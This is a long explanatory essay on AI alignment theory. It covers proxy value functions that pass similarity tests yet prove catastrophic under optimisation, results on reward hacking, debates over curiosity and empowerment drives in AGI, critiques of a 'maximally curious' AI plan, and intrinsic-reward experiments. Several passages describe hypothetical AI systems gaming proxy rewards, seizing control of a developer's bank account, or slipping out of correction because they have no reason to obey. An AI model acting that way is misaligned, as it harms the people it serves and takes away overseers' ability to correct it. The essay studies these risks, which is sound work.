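Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, whereas this method requires them to measure every attribute and its effect on U. He also considers stopping the optimisation when things start to get worse. That requires much less information, but the harm may appear late or have some other cause.

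### Can a test rule out a catastrophic agent?

Neth also criticises the model for covering only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy might include every attribute but give some the wrong weights, or use a simpler formula than U. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues study other kinds of error. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f, and then let the agent optimise the world.

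They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a target value function g, starting probabilities for the states and a level of optimising power k, and gives new probabilities. At k = 0, the probabilities are unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls. As k rises without limit, probability concentrates on states where g is close to its highest value, and the expected value of g approaches that highest value. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

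Cross and colleagues call an agent's value function catastrophic if optimising it without limit lowers expected human value to its minimum, whatever the optimiser and for all starting probabilities that give every state some chance. They also define partial catastrophes, in which expected human value ends at or below a chosen level η.

The first model has finitely many states, which people and the agent both rate from 0 to 1. The test allows the two ratings to differ on at most a fraction β of the states. In the example, an agent controls two switches on a railway as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash. The agent agrees with people about three of the four states but gives the crash a perfect score.

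| State | Human value | Agent's value | Probability at k = 0 | At k = 10 | At k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% | 99.3% |

The probabilities are for a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all four states equally likely. Expected human value falls from 0.50 to 0.26 and then to 0.006. The agent passes any test that allows a quarter of its ratings to be wrong.

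Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. If people don't rate all states equally and rate none at 1, a catastrophic value function can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. If β is smaller, the agent can't make even one error, so g must equal f. Otherwise, the agent can agree with people about every state except the worst, which it rates at 1. A railway with twenty switches has over a million settings, so the test would have to rule out even one error among them.

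Theorem 4.2 covers people who consider some states perfect. If they use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic value function can pass the test if and only if β is at least (m + 1)/|X|, where m is the number of states they rate at 1. Suppose people rate the state with both trains going straight at 1 instead of 0.9. An agent that overrates the crash now rates these two states equally, and an optimiser might choose the safe one. To guarantee a catastrophe, the agent must also underrate the safe state. In general, it must underrate all m perfect states and overrate one of the worst, which takes m + 1 errors. The test can therefore safely allow more errors when people consider more states perfect.

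This protection is only partial. When the two states tie at 1, the same Boltzmann optimiser still ends with a 50% chance of a crash. With 400 perfect states and one overrated crash, the chance would be 1 in 401. The result also depends on ratings being capped at 1. If the agent could rate the crash at 1.1, that one error would be enough to make it choose the crash, however many perfect states there were.

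The test counts errors regardless of their size. An agent that rated every railway state 0.01 too high would disagree with people about all four states and fail, although it would still choose to send both trains straight on. A drive that slightly changes the value of everything scores much worse on this test than a strong desire for crashes.

### What if the test allows small errors?

The second model addresses this problem. A state is now a point in an n-dimensional space, with each coordinate between 0 and 1, and value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The researchers choose a tolerance α and make sure that g and f differ by more than α with probability less than β when states are sampled from a probability density. Theorem 5.1 states that for every f, and for every α and β above zero, a catastrophic value function can pass this test.

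Suppose the state is the brightness of a reading room, from 0 to 1, and people's value for each state equals its brightness. The researchers choose an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, and sample brightness uniformly. An agent's value could match the human value except that it stays between 0.05 and 0.95 outside two very narrow regions. Within 0.002 of complete darkness, the agent's value rises to 1, and around the middle of the range it dips equally sharply to 0. The agent's value differs from the human value by more than 0.1 in less than 1% of cases, so the agent passes. But under strong optimisation it keeps the room dark. A hundred random checks would miss the spike about 82% of the time.

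This does not contradict the earlier limit of 2ε on the loss, because the test allows large errors in a small region. A strong optimiser will find that region if the errors put the highest score there.

In the third model, Cross and colleagues return to attributes and take up Neth's suggestion. The agent now cares about everything that people care about, and both always prefer more of each attribute, but they may disagree about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Suppose the possible amounts of the attributes are bounded. Theorem 6.1 states that optimising a value function of this kind can reduce human value to η or less if and only if there is a state worth at most η in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

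For instance, a restaurant's agent may value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some function that rises with both is highest when the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and makes as many meals as possible, regardless of satisfaction. In the website example, one state of this kind has 10 units of revenue and none of the other three attributes, so U can fall to 10 even if the agent values all four.

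But it takes a large error in the weights to get near that result. If the website's system gives revenue twice its correct weight and weighs the other three attributes correctly, it reaches a U of 18.9 out of 20. At ten times the correct weight, it still reaches 12.8. The agent never wastes resources that could raise one attribute without lowering another, so human value can reach its absolute minimum only if the set of possible states has a shape that Cross and colleagues call unnatural.

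### Is any imperfect reward function completely safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a stronger kind of safety. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by their expected total reward. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

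Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot is certain either to clean or not to clean each room.

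The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy is to toss a coin and clean the attic on heads, and another is always to clean the kitchen. The proxy values are 0.5 for the first policy and 0 for the second, but the true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens. If all random policies are available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them rates all policies equally. This still holds if policies that score badly, or policies that act very randomly, are ruled out. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Expected reward then varies smoothly with the policy's probabilities, so if two reward functions imply different trade-offs,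 they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With only finitely many policies, there may be no pair close enough for this to happen, and every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets an unhackable pair this way, by considering only a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward.

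It follows that U and U + λD are hackable for any positive λ, unless D leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But the loss is at most λ times the range of D, so a hackable pair can be almost harmless. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest that future work might ignore disagreements below a certain size. They also point out that the definition treats both kinds of disagreement alike. It counts a case where a dishwashing robot's proxy undervalues a way to solve climate change, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover one and it would do no harm if it did.

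### How likely is a harmful proxy?

Cross and colleagues write that they have proved only that catastrophic value functions exist, and that estimating how likely these are would require assuming which functions training tends to produce. Skalse and colleagues likewise warn that hackable rewards often don't lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand and observed reward hacking in five of nine settings.

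The railway example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the agent is wrong about one of the four states, chosen at random, and its wrong rating is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The crash becomes its favourite only if the error falls on the crash and the rating is above 0.9. The theorem proves that such an agent exists, but the chance of getting one here is 1 in 40.

With more switches, random errors become much more dangerous. Suppose there are a million states, the best is still worth 0.9, and the agent is wrong about 1% of them. About a thousand of its 10,000 wrong ratings will be above 0.9, so the state it rates highest will almost certainly be one it is wrong about. If the errors have nothing to do with human values, it has in effect picked a state at random. That is disastrous if most settings of the switches cause a crash, but tolerable if few do.

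Trained systems probably don't make errors of this kind, because they tend to give similar ratings to similar states. Suppose the agent's value in the reading room can't change more than twice as fast as the human value. If the agent rates complete darkness at 1, it must disagree with people by more than 0.1 over at least 30% of the range, which a test would easily catch. This protection weakens as the number of dimensions grows. With ten dimensions, the disagreement can fit into less than six millionths of the space if the same limits on how fast values change apply and the worst state is in a corner.

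The harm also depends on where the agent starts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the true reward in a system with five possible outputs. Each proxy's largest error is 0.9. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, and as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and later falls to 0.40. The second proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the beginning. Restricting the system to one family of policies kept the true reward at 0.60 with the first proxy, but it could still fall to 0.04 with the second.

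An error in the proxy can do harm without changing which output the proxy ranks highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case where a bad output is more common than the best one at the start of training. If the proxy rates the bad output above the current average, training can get stuck near it for a while. Theorems about unlimited optimisation don't cover this kind of harm, and they can also make a proxy look worse than it would be in practice. For example, at k = 1 the railway agent's chance of causing a crash is 31%, up from 25% with no optimisation, and expected human value falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

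Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go beyond existence proofs by treating the environment, the true reward and the proxy as random. They compare two robots built with no information about what people want. A robot whose policy is an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function will rearrange the world into whatever scores highest. They assume that nearly all outcomes are worth about zero to people, that a few are very good or very bad, and that the superintelligent robot therefore does much worse than the untrained one. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the two robots' results.

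Under these conditions, they prove that a very capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes is safe only if its designers supply an impractical amount of information about the true reward. A million answers to yes-or-no questions carry at most a million bits. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

This result comes closer to an estimate of likelihood than the other theorems do, but it depends heavily on the assumption that optimising an arbitrary goal is far worse than incompetence. That assumption is close to Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile, so someone who doubts the thesis will probably doubt the assumption too. As an agent's goal, D alone fits the paper's description of a reward function with no information about what people want, but U + λD does not, because it includes the whole of U.

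## Does an artificial agent need curiosity, and would it compete with other goals?

A designer has no reason to accept the harm an unrelated drive does if the agent works just as well without it. But an agent without curiosity might never learn enough to be useful. Byrnes thinks that an agent trained by reinforcement learning probably needs a curiosity drive to succeed in a complex environment, so he expects developers to write one into the reward function. He also thinks this is bad for alignment, or getting an AI system to try to do what people want. A curious agent may sacrifice things that people value to satisfy its curiosity.

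### Saving someone from a fire

Byrnes made these claims in an online discussion in which some people seemed to think curious AI systems were good. One commenter replied that curiosity could be good or bad, and that an AI system that has to save someone from a burning house should be curious enough to consider every option, including the bad ones, before it chooses.

Byrnes answered that this example is about capability, meaning whether a system that is trying to save him will succeed. He was asking whether it would try at all, which he illustrated with the robot that can't decide between rescuing him and watching him burn. A curiosity drive could improve a robot's capability by helping it find the back door when it is trying to rescue him but would otherwise overlook that route. The drive could also create an alignment problem by making a robot that knows about the back door stay at the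 window to watch.

Byrnes added that developers could perhaps switch the drive off once a system was intelligent enough to reflect on its own thinking. It would still consider all the options, because it would want him to survive and would know that considering them helps. People also seek out information because it serves a goal. Byrnes has read extremely boring books because he expected them to help with something he wanted to do. His curiosity didn't help, since almost anything else would have been more interesting. A curiosity drive can therefore compete even with the search for useful information.

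The commenter still thought that switching curiosity off would end badly, because situations change and the robot might fail to notice a fire hose or the heat of the floor. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive not to lose its queen, because it might otherwise fail to protect her when the situation changes. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays very well without such a drive, having learned when losing the queen is bad. Similarly, Byrnes argued, if we can see that a robot isn't looking around enough, a sufficiently intelligent robot can see this too and correct it.

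The analogy is convincing for an agent that already knows a lot, but less so for a beginner. A program that loses its queen will usually lose the game soon afterwards, so it gets plenty of evidence that queens matter, whereas a robot that never looks around may never find out that there was a hose. AlphaZero's designers also helped it explore by adding random noise to its choice of moves during training. Its success shows that an agent can explore without being rewarded for it, but not that an agent can learn without exploring.

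### Which drives would developers include?

Byrnes gives a fuller account in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) that works on similar principles to the human brain. He thinks more than 90% of the brain starts out knowing nothing and learns during a person's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and sends rewards to the part that learns. He sorts the things developers might put in an AGI's version of this smaller part into three categories:

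| Category | Examples | Do people have them? | Would AGIs have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whatever general intelligence requires | Perhaps curiosity, and a drive to pay attention to people, language and technology | Yes | Yes |
| B: everything else in the human version | The instincts behind love, guilt and loyalty; hunger; fear of spiders | Usually | Only if researchers work out how they function and developers include them |
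| C: any other possibility | Drives to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell | No | Yes, unless someone persuades developers to leave them out |

He puts social instincts in category B partly because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and still understand the world well.

If Byrnes is right about the categories, curiosity could be more dangerous in an AGI than it is in most people. Someone who passes a burning house may be curious about it, but will usually also feel sympathy for the people inside. An AGI could have curiosity without sympathy, because only curiosity helps it learn.

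Byrnes regards the need for curiosity as a bootstrapping problem. An AGI that already understands the world can look for surprises because it has learned that they help it achieve goals, such as inventing solar cells. An AGI at the start of training knows nothing about the world or itself, so he thinks it needs a reward for curiosity until it learns this.

Byrnes also doubts that curiosity would be enough, because it has no particular direction. His example is Rule 110, which turns one row of black and white squares into the next. Each square's new colour depends only on its old colour and those of its two neighbours, but repeating the rule can produce endlessly complicated patterns. A curious AGI might run Rule 110 in its head for ever, or study the shapes of clouds, and ignore people and technology completely. This is why category A may include a drive to pay attention to certain things.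 He thinks evidence from newborn babies suggests that the human brainstem directs attention to faces and speech.

A better definition of curiosity would solve part of this problem. A University of Oxford lecture handout describes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's view that a curious agent wants patterns it can make progress in learning. Random noise contains a lot of information, but it would bore such an agent because it has no patterns to learn. A dark room would bore it too, because the agent would immediately learn the little there is to learn. But Rule 110 does have patterns to learn, so an agent that is curious in Schmidhuber's sense could still spend its life on them.

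### Can an agent seek information without being curious?

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI researcher Nate Soares accepts that a capable AI system will need the behaviour that curiosity produces, but he suspects that the system won't care about curiosity for its own sake.

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an alternative to curiosity. An agent can estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out before choosing.

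Suppose a driver can take a main road, which always takes 40 minutes, or a coast road, which takes 30 minutes on half of all days and 60 on the others. The coast road takes 45 minutes on average, so if she knows nothing about today's traffic, she should take the main road. If she reads a traffic report first, she can take the coast road on its good days and the main road on the others, for an average of 35 minutes. The report saves her 5 minutes on average, so she should read it if reading it takes less time than that. If the coast road took 45 minutes even on good days, the report could never change her choice and would be worth nothing to her, though a driver with a curiosity drive might still read it.

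When an agent seeks information in this way, the information's value comes entirely from the agent's utility function U. The agent investigates only when it expects a net gain in U, so this curiosity doesn't compete with its other goals.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that an agent could learn that odd things are sometimes worth investigating, even if nobody can calculate the value of some information in advance. It could learn this from cases such as a curious person digging up an odd-looking patch of soil for no good reason and finding buried treasure. The agent might then always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging took little effort. It could also improve this policy much faster than evolution improves an instinct. Human curiosity is not very well tuned to useful knowledge. For a long time, people were content with the explanation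 that Thor was throwing lightning bolts, and students today are often bored by the much more useful mathematics of what really happens.

An agent with a good policy of this kind would have no reason to give itself a curiosity drive. When you drive to the shops, you open the car door because you want to get in or out. A pill that made you love opening car doors wouldn't make you any better at shopping, and you might keep opening doors instead of going to the shops.

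If Anyone Builds It also suggests that even an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation that wastes fewer resources. This is less convincing. The same supplement describes a machine that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to become one that wants happiness, since it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an agent that values discovery for its own sake should refuse to give up its curiosity, since it would then make fewer discoveries of the kind it values. An agent that maximises U + λD has no reason to delete D just because D lowers U. A footnote accounts for this by limiting the pressure towards efficiency to systems that don't otherwise prefer to be curious. Designers who build in curiosity therefore can't count on the agent to remove it.

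### How would a learner get that far?

Another commenter on Soares's post expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives unless people make a considerable effort to prevent it. A superintelligent system could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but it has to become superintelligent first. A curiosity drive gives the agent extra rewards, so it can improve its abilities through play without waiting to succeed at a task.

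This objection is consistent with most of what Soares says. He denies that a mature mind needs to value curiosity, while the commenter predicts how people will train an immature one. Byrnes accepts both points. Whether a curiosity drive is necessary depends on how much an agent can work out before it has learned anything.

In theory, an agent could explore well without a separate drive for curiosity. AIXI, an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers all computable environments and plans to maximize its reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that AIXI needs no separate solution to the problem of exploration because it evaluates all possible futures, including those in which it learns something useful. But no real computer could carry out AIXI's calculations. A practical agent has to learn an approximate model of the world, and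 without some way to seek varied experience, it may settle for a poor strategy and never discover a better one.

A curiosity drive is only one way to get varied experience. The writer Gwern argues this in a comment under Soares's post, and he also published the comment on his own site as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He thinks curiosity emerges only when the environment contains some novelty, but not so much that learning about it is useless. The agent must also be able to use what it learns, which is why plants aren't curious, and it must have a memory and live long enough to benefit. Kittens have to practise pouncing because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into a kitten, but a manufacturer could copy a trained network into every new robot cat.

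Agents that share their experience may need very little curiosity individually. Gwern says even epsilon-greedy exploration works surprisingly well. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the best action it knows, but occasionally takes a random one. If a robot has ten possible actions and acts at random a tenth of the time, it tries any particular action it would otherwise neglect about once in a hundred steps. In a fleet of 10,000 such robots, about a hundred will try that action at each step, and the rest can learn from the results.

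This works less well when a discovery requires several unusual actions in a row. With five such actions, the chance of success is one in ten billion per attempt, so each robot would need about a million attempts before the fleet could expect a single success. Gwern's other suggestion, posterior sampling, is better suited to such cases. Each robot receives one hypothesis about the world, drawn at random according to how probable each one is given what the fleet knows. The robot then acts as if its hypothesis were certainly true until it succeeds or is destroyed. The fleet as a whole explores very efficiently, even though no single robot seems to be exploring.

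Machines can also learn from records of what people have done. Gwern points to the huge amount of video of people attempting stupid stunts, which may save a robot from attempting them itself. He also notes that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, does extremely well although its design doesn't explicitly include animal-like drives. This is good evidence that a very capable system doesn't always need a curiosity drive of its own. But GPT-4 learned from text written by people who had one, so it is weaker evidence about a system that has to discover things nobody has written down.

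The requirement is therefore probably weaker than Byrnes suggests. A learner needs some source of varied experience, and a curiosity drive is a convenient one. Developers may still choose it because it takes few resources and works well, and the agent may then keep it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* likewise acknowledges that a system rewarded for random exploration during training might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though these probably wouldn't be much like human curiosity.

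### Is a drive for control even harder to avoid?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, goes further than Byrnes. In a long exchange with Byrnes, he argued that curiosity and empowerment (roughly, an agent's ability to influence its future) are the simplest and most important human drives, and that AGI could hardly avoid having them.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* proposes empowerment as a general utility function, so that designers don't have to invent a new one for every case. It defines empowerment as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. In symbols, if A is the agent's action and S is what results from it, empowerment is

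max I(A; S),

where I(A; S) is the number of bits of information that the action gives about the result, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices between actions. If the agent can predict exactly what each action will do, this is just the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different results it can bring about.

For example, a robot on a floor of square tiles can stay where it is or move one tile north, south, east or west. In the middle of a room it can reach five different tiles in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives 1.58 bits. If its motor is dead it can reach only its own tile, which gives 0. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid corners and keep its motor working, even if nobody has told it to do either. Cannell reports in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that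 simulated agents with this kind of drive move to the centres of rooms and learn to use keys, open doors and escape from predators.

Cannell argues that the drive is nearly unavoidable because real-world rewards are scarce. Unlike a video game player, who constantly earns points, an agent in the real world seldom learns whether it is getting closer to a distant goal. Since more control is useful for almost any long-term goal, the agent can treat control as a reward in the meantime. Curiosity follows from empowerment, because an agent that can't predict the results of its actions can't control much. In Cannell's account, intelligent agents first seek surprises, then control, and finally use that control to get what they want.

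Cannell thinks empowerment would also keep an agent from getting stuck on Rule 110, presumably because finding patterns internally doesn't increase its control over the world. But a badly defined empowerment drive has a similar weakness. If an agent measures its influence on what it observes, it can get nearly the highest score in a text-based world by using a command that repeats whatever it types. In a three-dimensional world, it could do the same with a mirror. Cannell proposes measuring influence on the state of the world instead.

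Byrnes replies that a curious agent doesn't also need a drive for power, because it can work out for itself that power is useful. He still thinks the agent would need a drive to pay attention to people. Cannell disagrees, arguing that babies hear so much speech that any good learning system would pick it up.

Neither Byrnes nor Cannell thinks these drives are safe on their own. Byrnes imagines a developer, Alice, who rewards an AGI for curiosity and for any increase in her bank balance. Cannell calls this an obvious disaster, because once the AGI is more capable than Alice, it no longer needs her and its best strategy is to take control of the account. He says developers should use such drives only to get learning started, and never as a system's sole or final goal. This is close to Byrnes's idea of switching curiosity off later.

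If a drive for empowerment remained, it could be very harmful, because it makes control itself the reward, and an agent can nearly always get a little more control. Cannell notes that innate human drives such as hunger and thirst are quickly satisfied, and he doesn't count empowerment among them. An agent can devote every additional resource it acquires to a drive that is never satisfied, as happened with the unlimited drive in the logarithmic example.

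Cannell proposes to avoid this conflict by having the AGI maximise people's empowerment instead of its own. It would then not have to learn the details of human values, since people could use their new power to get whatever they wanted. He describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase the number of states another agent could reach, without knowing that agent's goal. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and then got out of the way. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a narrow tunnel that led to a large reward.

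Byrnes objects that people want power to spend it on things like friendship, beauty and fun. An AGI that wanted people to have as much power as possible would not want them to spend it, and might even try to change them so that they no longer wished to. Cannell answers that the AGI could aim to maximise people's power at a particular date, such as 2048, and not care what they did with it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would solve the problem he raised, but he still doubts that people would want a future with as much empowerment as possible.

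### Would a maximally curious AI keep people around?

When Elon Musk introduced his AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed to make AI safe by making it "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a system trained to be good might become the opposite.

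*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a reply to a friend who found Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI reassuring, distinguishes people who want truth because it helps them make predictions from people who want it for its own sake, like a child who loves dinosaurs. If Musk's AI seeks truth only as a means, he hasn't specified the end. If it seeks truth for its own sake, its only goal is the drive D, with no utility function U to constrain it.

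Musk's comparison of Earth with Mars also leaves out most of the alternatives. A maximally curious and very powerful AI would compare Earth as it is with everything else it could do with Earth. Soares similarly objects in a footnote that keeping humans around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

The blogger Scott Alexander develops this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes curiosity and sympathises with Musk's reluctance to impose one group's morality on everyone. But he notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies.

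An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might decide that simulations were a more efficient way to study people. It might discover that our fingerprints are our most complex feature, and grow a trillion fingers in vats. Even if it began by helping people flourish, it would eventually learn all it could from that and move on, perhaps to intelligent lizards. Alexander says that scientists have occasionally made colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats swim before they drown.

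One advantage of Musk's plan is that a curious AI, unlike a paperclip maximiser, has a reason not to destroy anything it hasn't finished studying. This might protect people for a while, but the protection would weaken as the AI learned more about them. Curiosity also wouldn't require the AI to treat them well.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could reliably make an AI maximally curious in the sense Musk intends. Suppose developers reward an AI for every action that seems curious, such as uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala or sending probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI may learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and might eventually destroy the solar system because an empty one is easier to know completely. Or it may become curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate matters. Alexander suspects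 that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something very boring satisfies the definition better than people do, perhaps the cellular automaton Rule 110.

Alexander's last objection is that mistakes would be harder to correct. If Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could tell it to be maximally curious, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he made it maximally curious from the start, it would have no reason to obey him. It would also be harder to test on ordinary work, and it might find insects more interesting than making later AI systems safe. Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this isn't the whole plan for keeping it safe.

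xAI has since described itself as a company that builds AI to accelerate human scientific discovery, with a mission to advance "our collective understanding of the universe". This keeps Musk's interest in the universe, but the understanding is now supposed to be ours. An AI doesn't have to be curious to help with that, any more than a telescope does. The company also has a safety framework, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dismisses as "no good very bad" in *AI #132 Part 2*.

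## What happens when trained agents are rewarded for something besides their task?

Researchers have rewarded artificial agents for things other than their tasks since the 1990s, so there is some evidence about how much such rewards help and how much harm they do. In the usual design, an agent receives a task reward and a bonus at every step and learns to maximize their combined total. This is an instance of U + λD, with the task reward as U and the bonus as D.

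Most of these experiments date from 1998 to 2023. Their agents began with no knowledge of the world and learned to play simple games or find their way through mazes.

### Finding rewards that are far apart

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player explores rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls. Even a perfect player often goes hundreds of steps without scoring. An agent that acts at random picks up the first key only once every few hundred thousand steps, so an agent that learns only from points has very little to learn from.

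In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a bonus for novelty. One neural network, whose weights are random and never change, turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to predict these numbers for the screens the agent has seen. Its error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar, so the agent receives this error as its bonus.

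They compared this agent with one that received only points, and with one that received points and a bonus for surprise. The surprise bonus was the error in predicting what the agent would see after its next action. These were the average final scores in six games:

| Game | Points only | Points and novelty | Points and surprise | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
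| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The novelty bonus more than tripled the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. It made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and no agent found any points in *Pitfall!*. So the novelty bonus helped a lot in some games where points were hard to find, and did almost no harm in the others. The surprise bonus helped in *Venture*, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent did much worse with it than with no bonus.

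Burda and colleagues also trained agents with novelty as their only reward. These agents still found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. Four of the five runs had a best score of 6,700. But the agents didn't keep scoring well, because picking up a key was no longer new after they had done it many times. An agent that cares only about D may pass through states with a high U, but it has no reason to go back to them.

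In a simpler example, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*) put an agent in a maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. With only this reward, the agent never found the goal, so it had nothing to learn from. Adding a bonus for surprise usually taught it to reach the goal every time. They also tested the bonus on five Atari games where points are rare, weighting points at 1 and surprise at 0.01, and it raised the score in four.

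### Can curiosity alone teach an agent to play?

The same study trained agents with surprise as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agent outscored one acting at random in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how it represented the screen, although it never received its score.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The more bricks the agent knocks out, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, so a curious agent keeps knocking them out and collects points by accident. It also avoids losing its last life, but only because the game would then restart with a pattern of bricks it has seen many times.

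Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because people designed the games. A designer who wants to keep players interested will show them new things as they get better, so novelty and success tend to go together. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than a random one. The researchers attribute such cases to a weak correlation between exploration and score, or to poor exploration by the agent.

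A curious agent can also seem to play well without trying to win. When agents rewarded for surprise controlled both paddles in a game of *Pong*, neither side learned to beat the other. The rallies got longer until the emulator running the game stopped responding and began cycling through background colours. Someone who saw only the early rallies might have thought that both players were trying to win.

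### Why can a different reward produce better results?

An agent that maximises U must score at least as high on U as one that maximises U + λD in the same situation. Yet the agents with a novelty bonus often scored more points than those without one. This happens because none of these agents actually maximises its objective. They have to learn what to do, and they can fail to learn it.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) distinguished the designer's goal from the reward the designer gives the agent, and searched for the reward that made the agent perform best on the designer's goal.

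In one experiment, an agent moves around a nine-square grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible. But the agent can't see a worm unless it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has searched.

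The agent earned extra reward for doing things it hadn't done recently. If it had last taken an action in its current state c steps ago, taking that action again earned 1 − 1/c. Repeating an action after two steps therefore earned 0.5, and repeating it after a hundred earned 0.99.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on things not done recently | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
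| Rewarded only for eating | 1 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has searched | – | – | 115.3 |

The agent rewarded only for eating ate fewer than two worms, on average, in 200,000 steps. It probably kept returning to where it had last found a worm, the only place where a new one never appears. The best reward weighted doing something different almost seven times as heavily as eating, and the agent given that reward ate nearly 15,000 worms. It still did worse than an agent with a good memory, which didn't need the extra reward.

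Sorg and colleagues then let the agent see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. It never needed to plan more than eight steps. The extra reward gave no benefit at eight steps or more, because the agent could already plan its way to every worm, or at zero steps, because it couldn't use any reward to plan. Between those limits, the extra reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as two further steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without any limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

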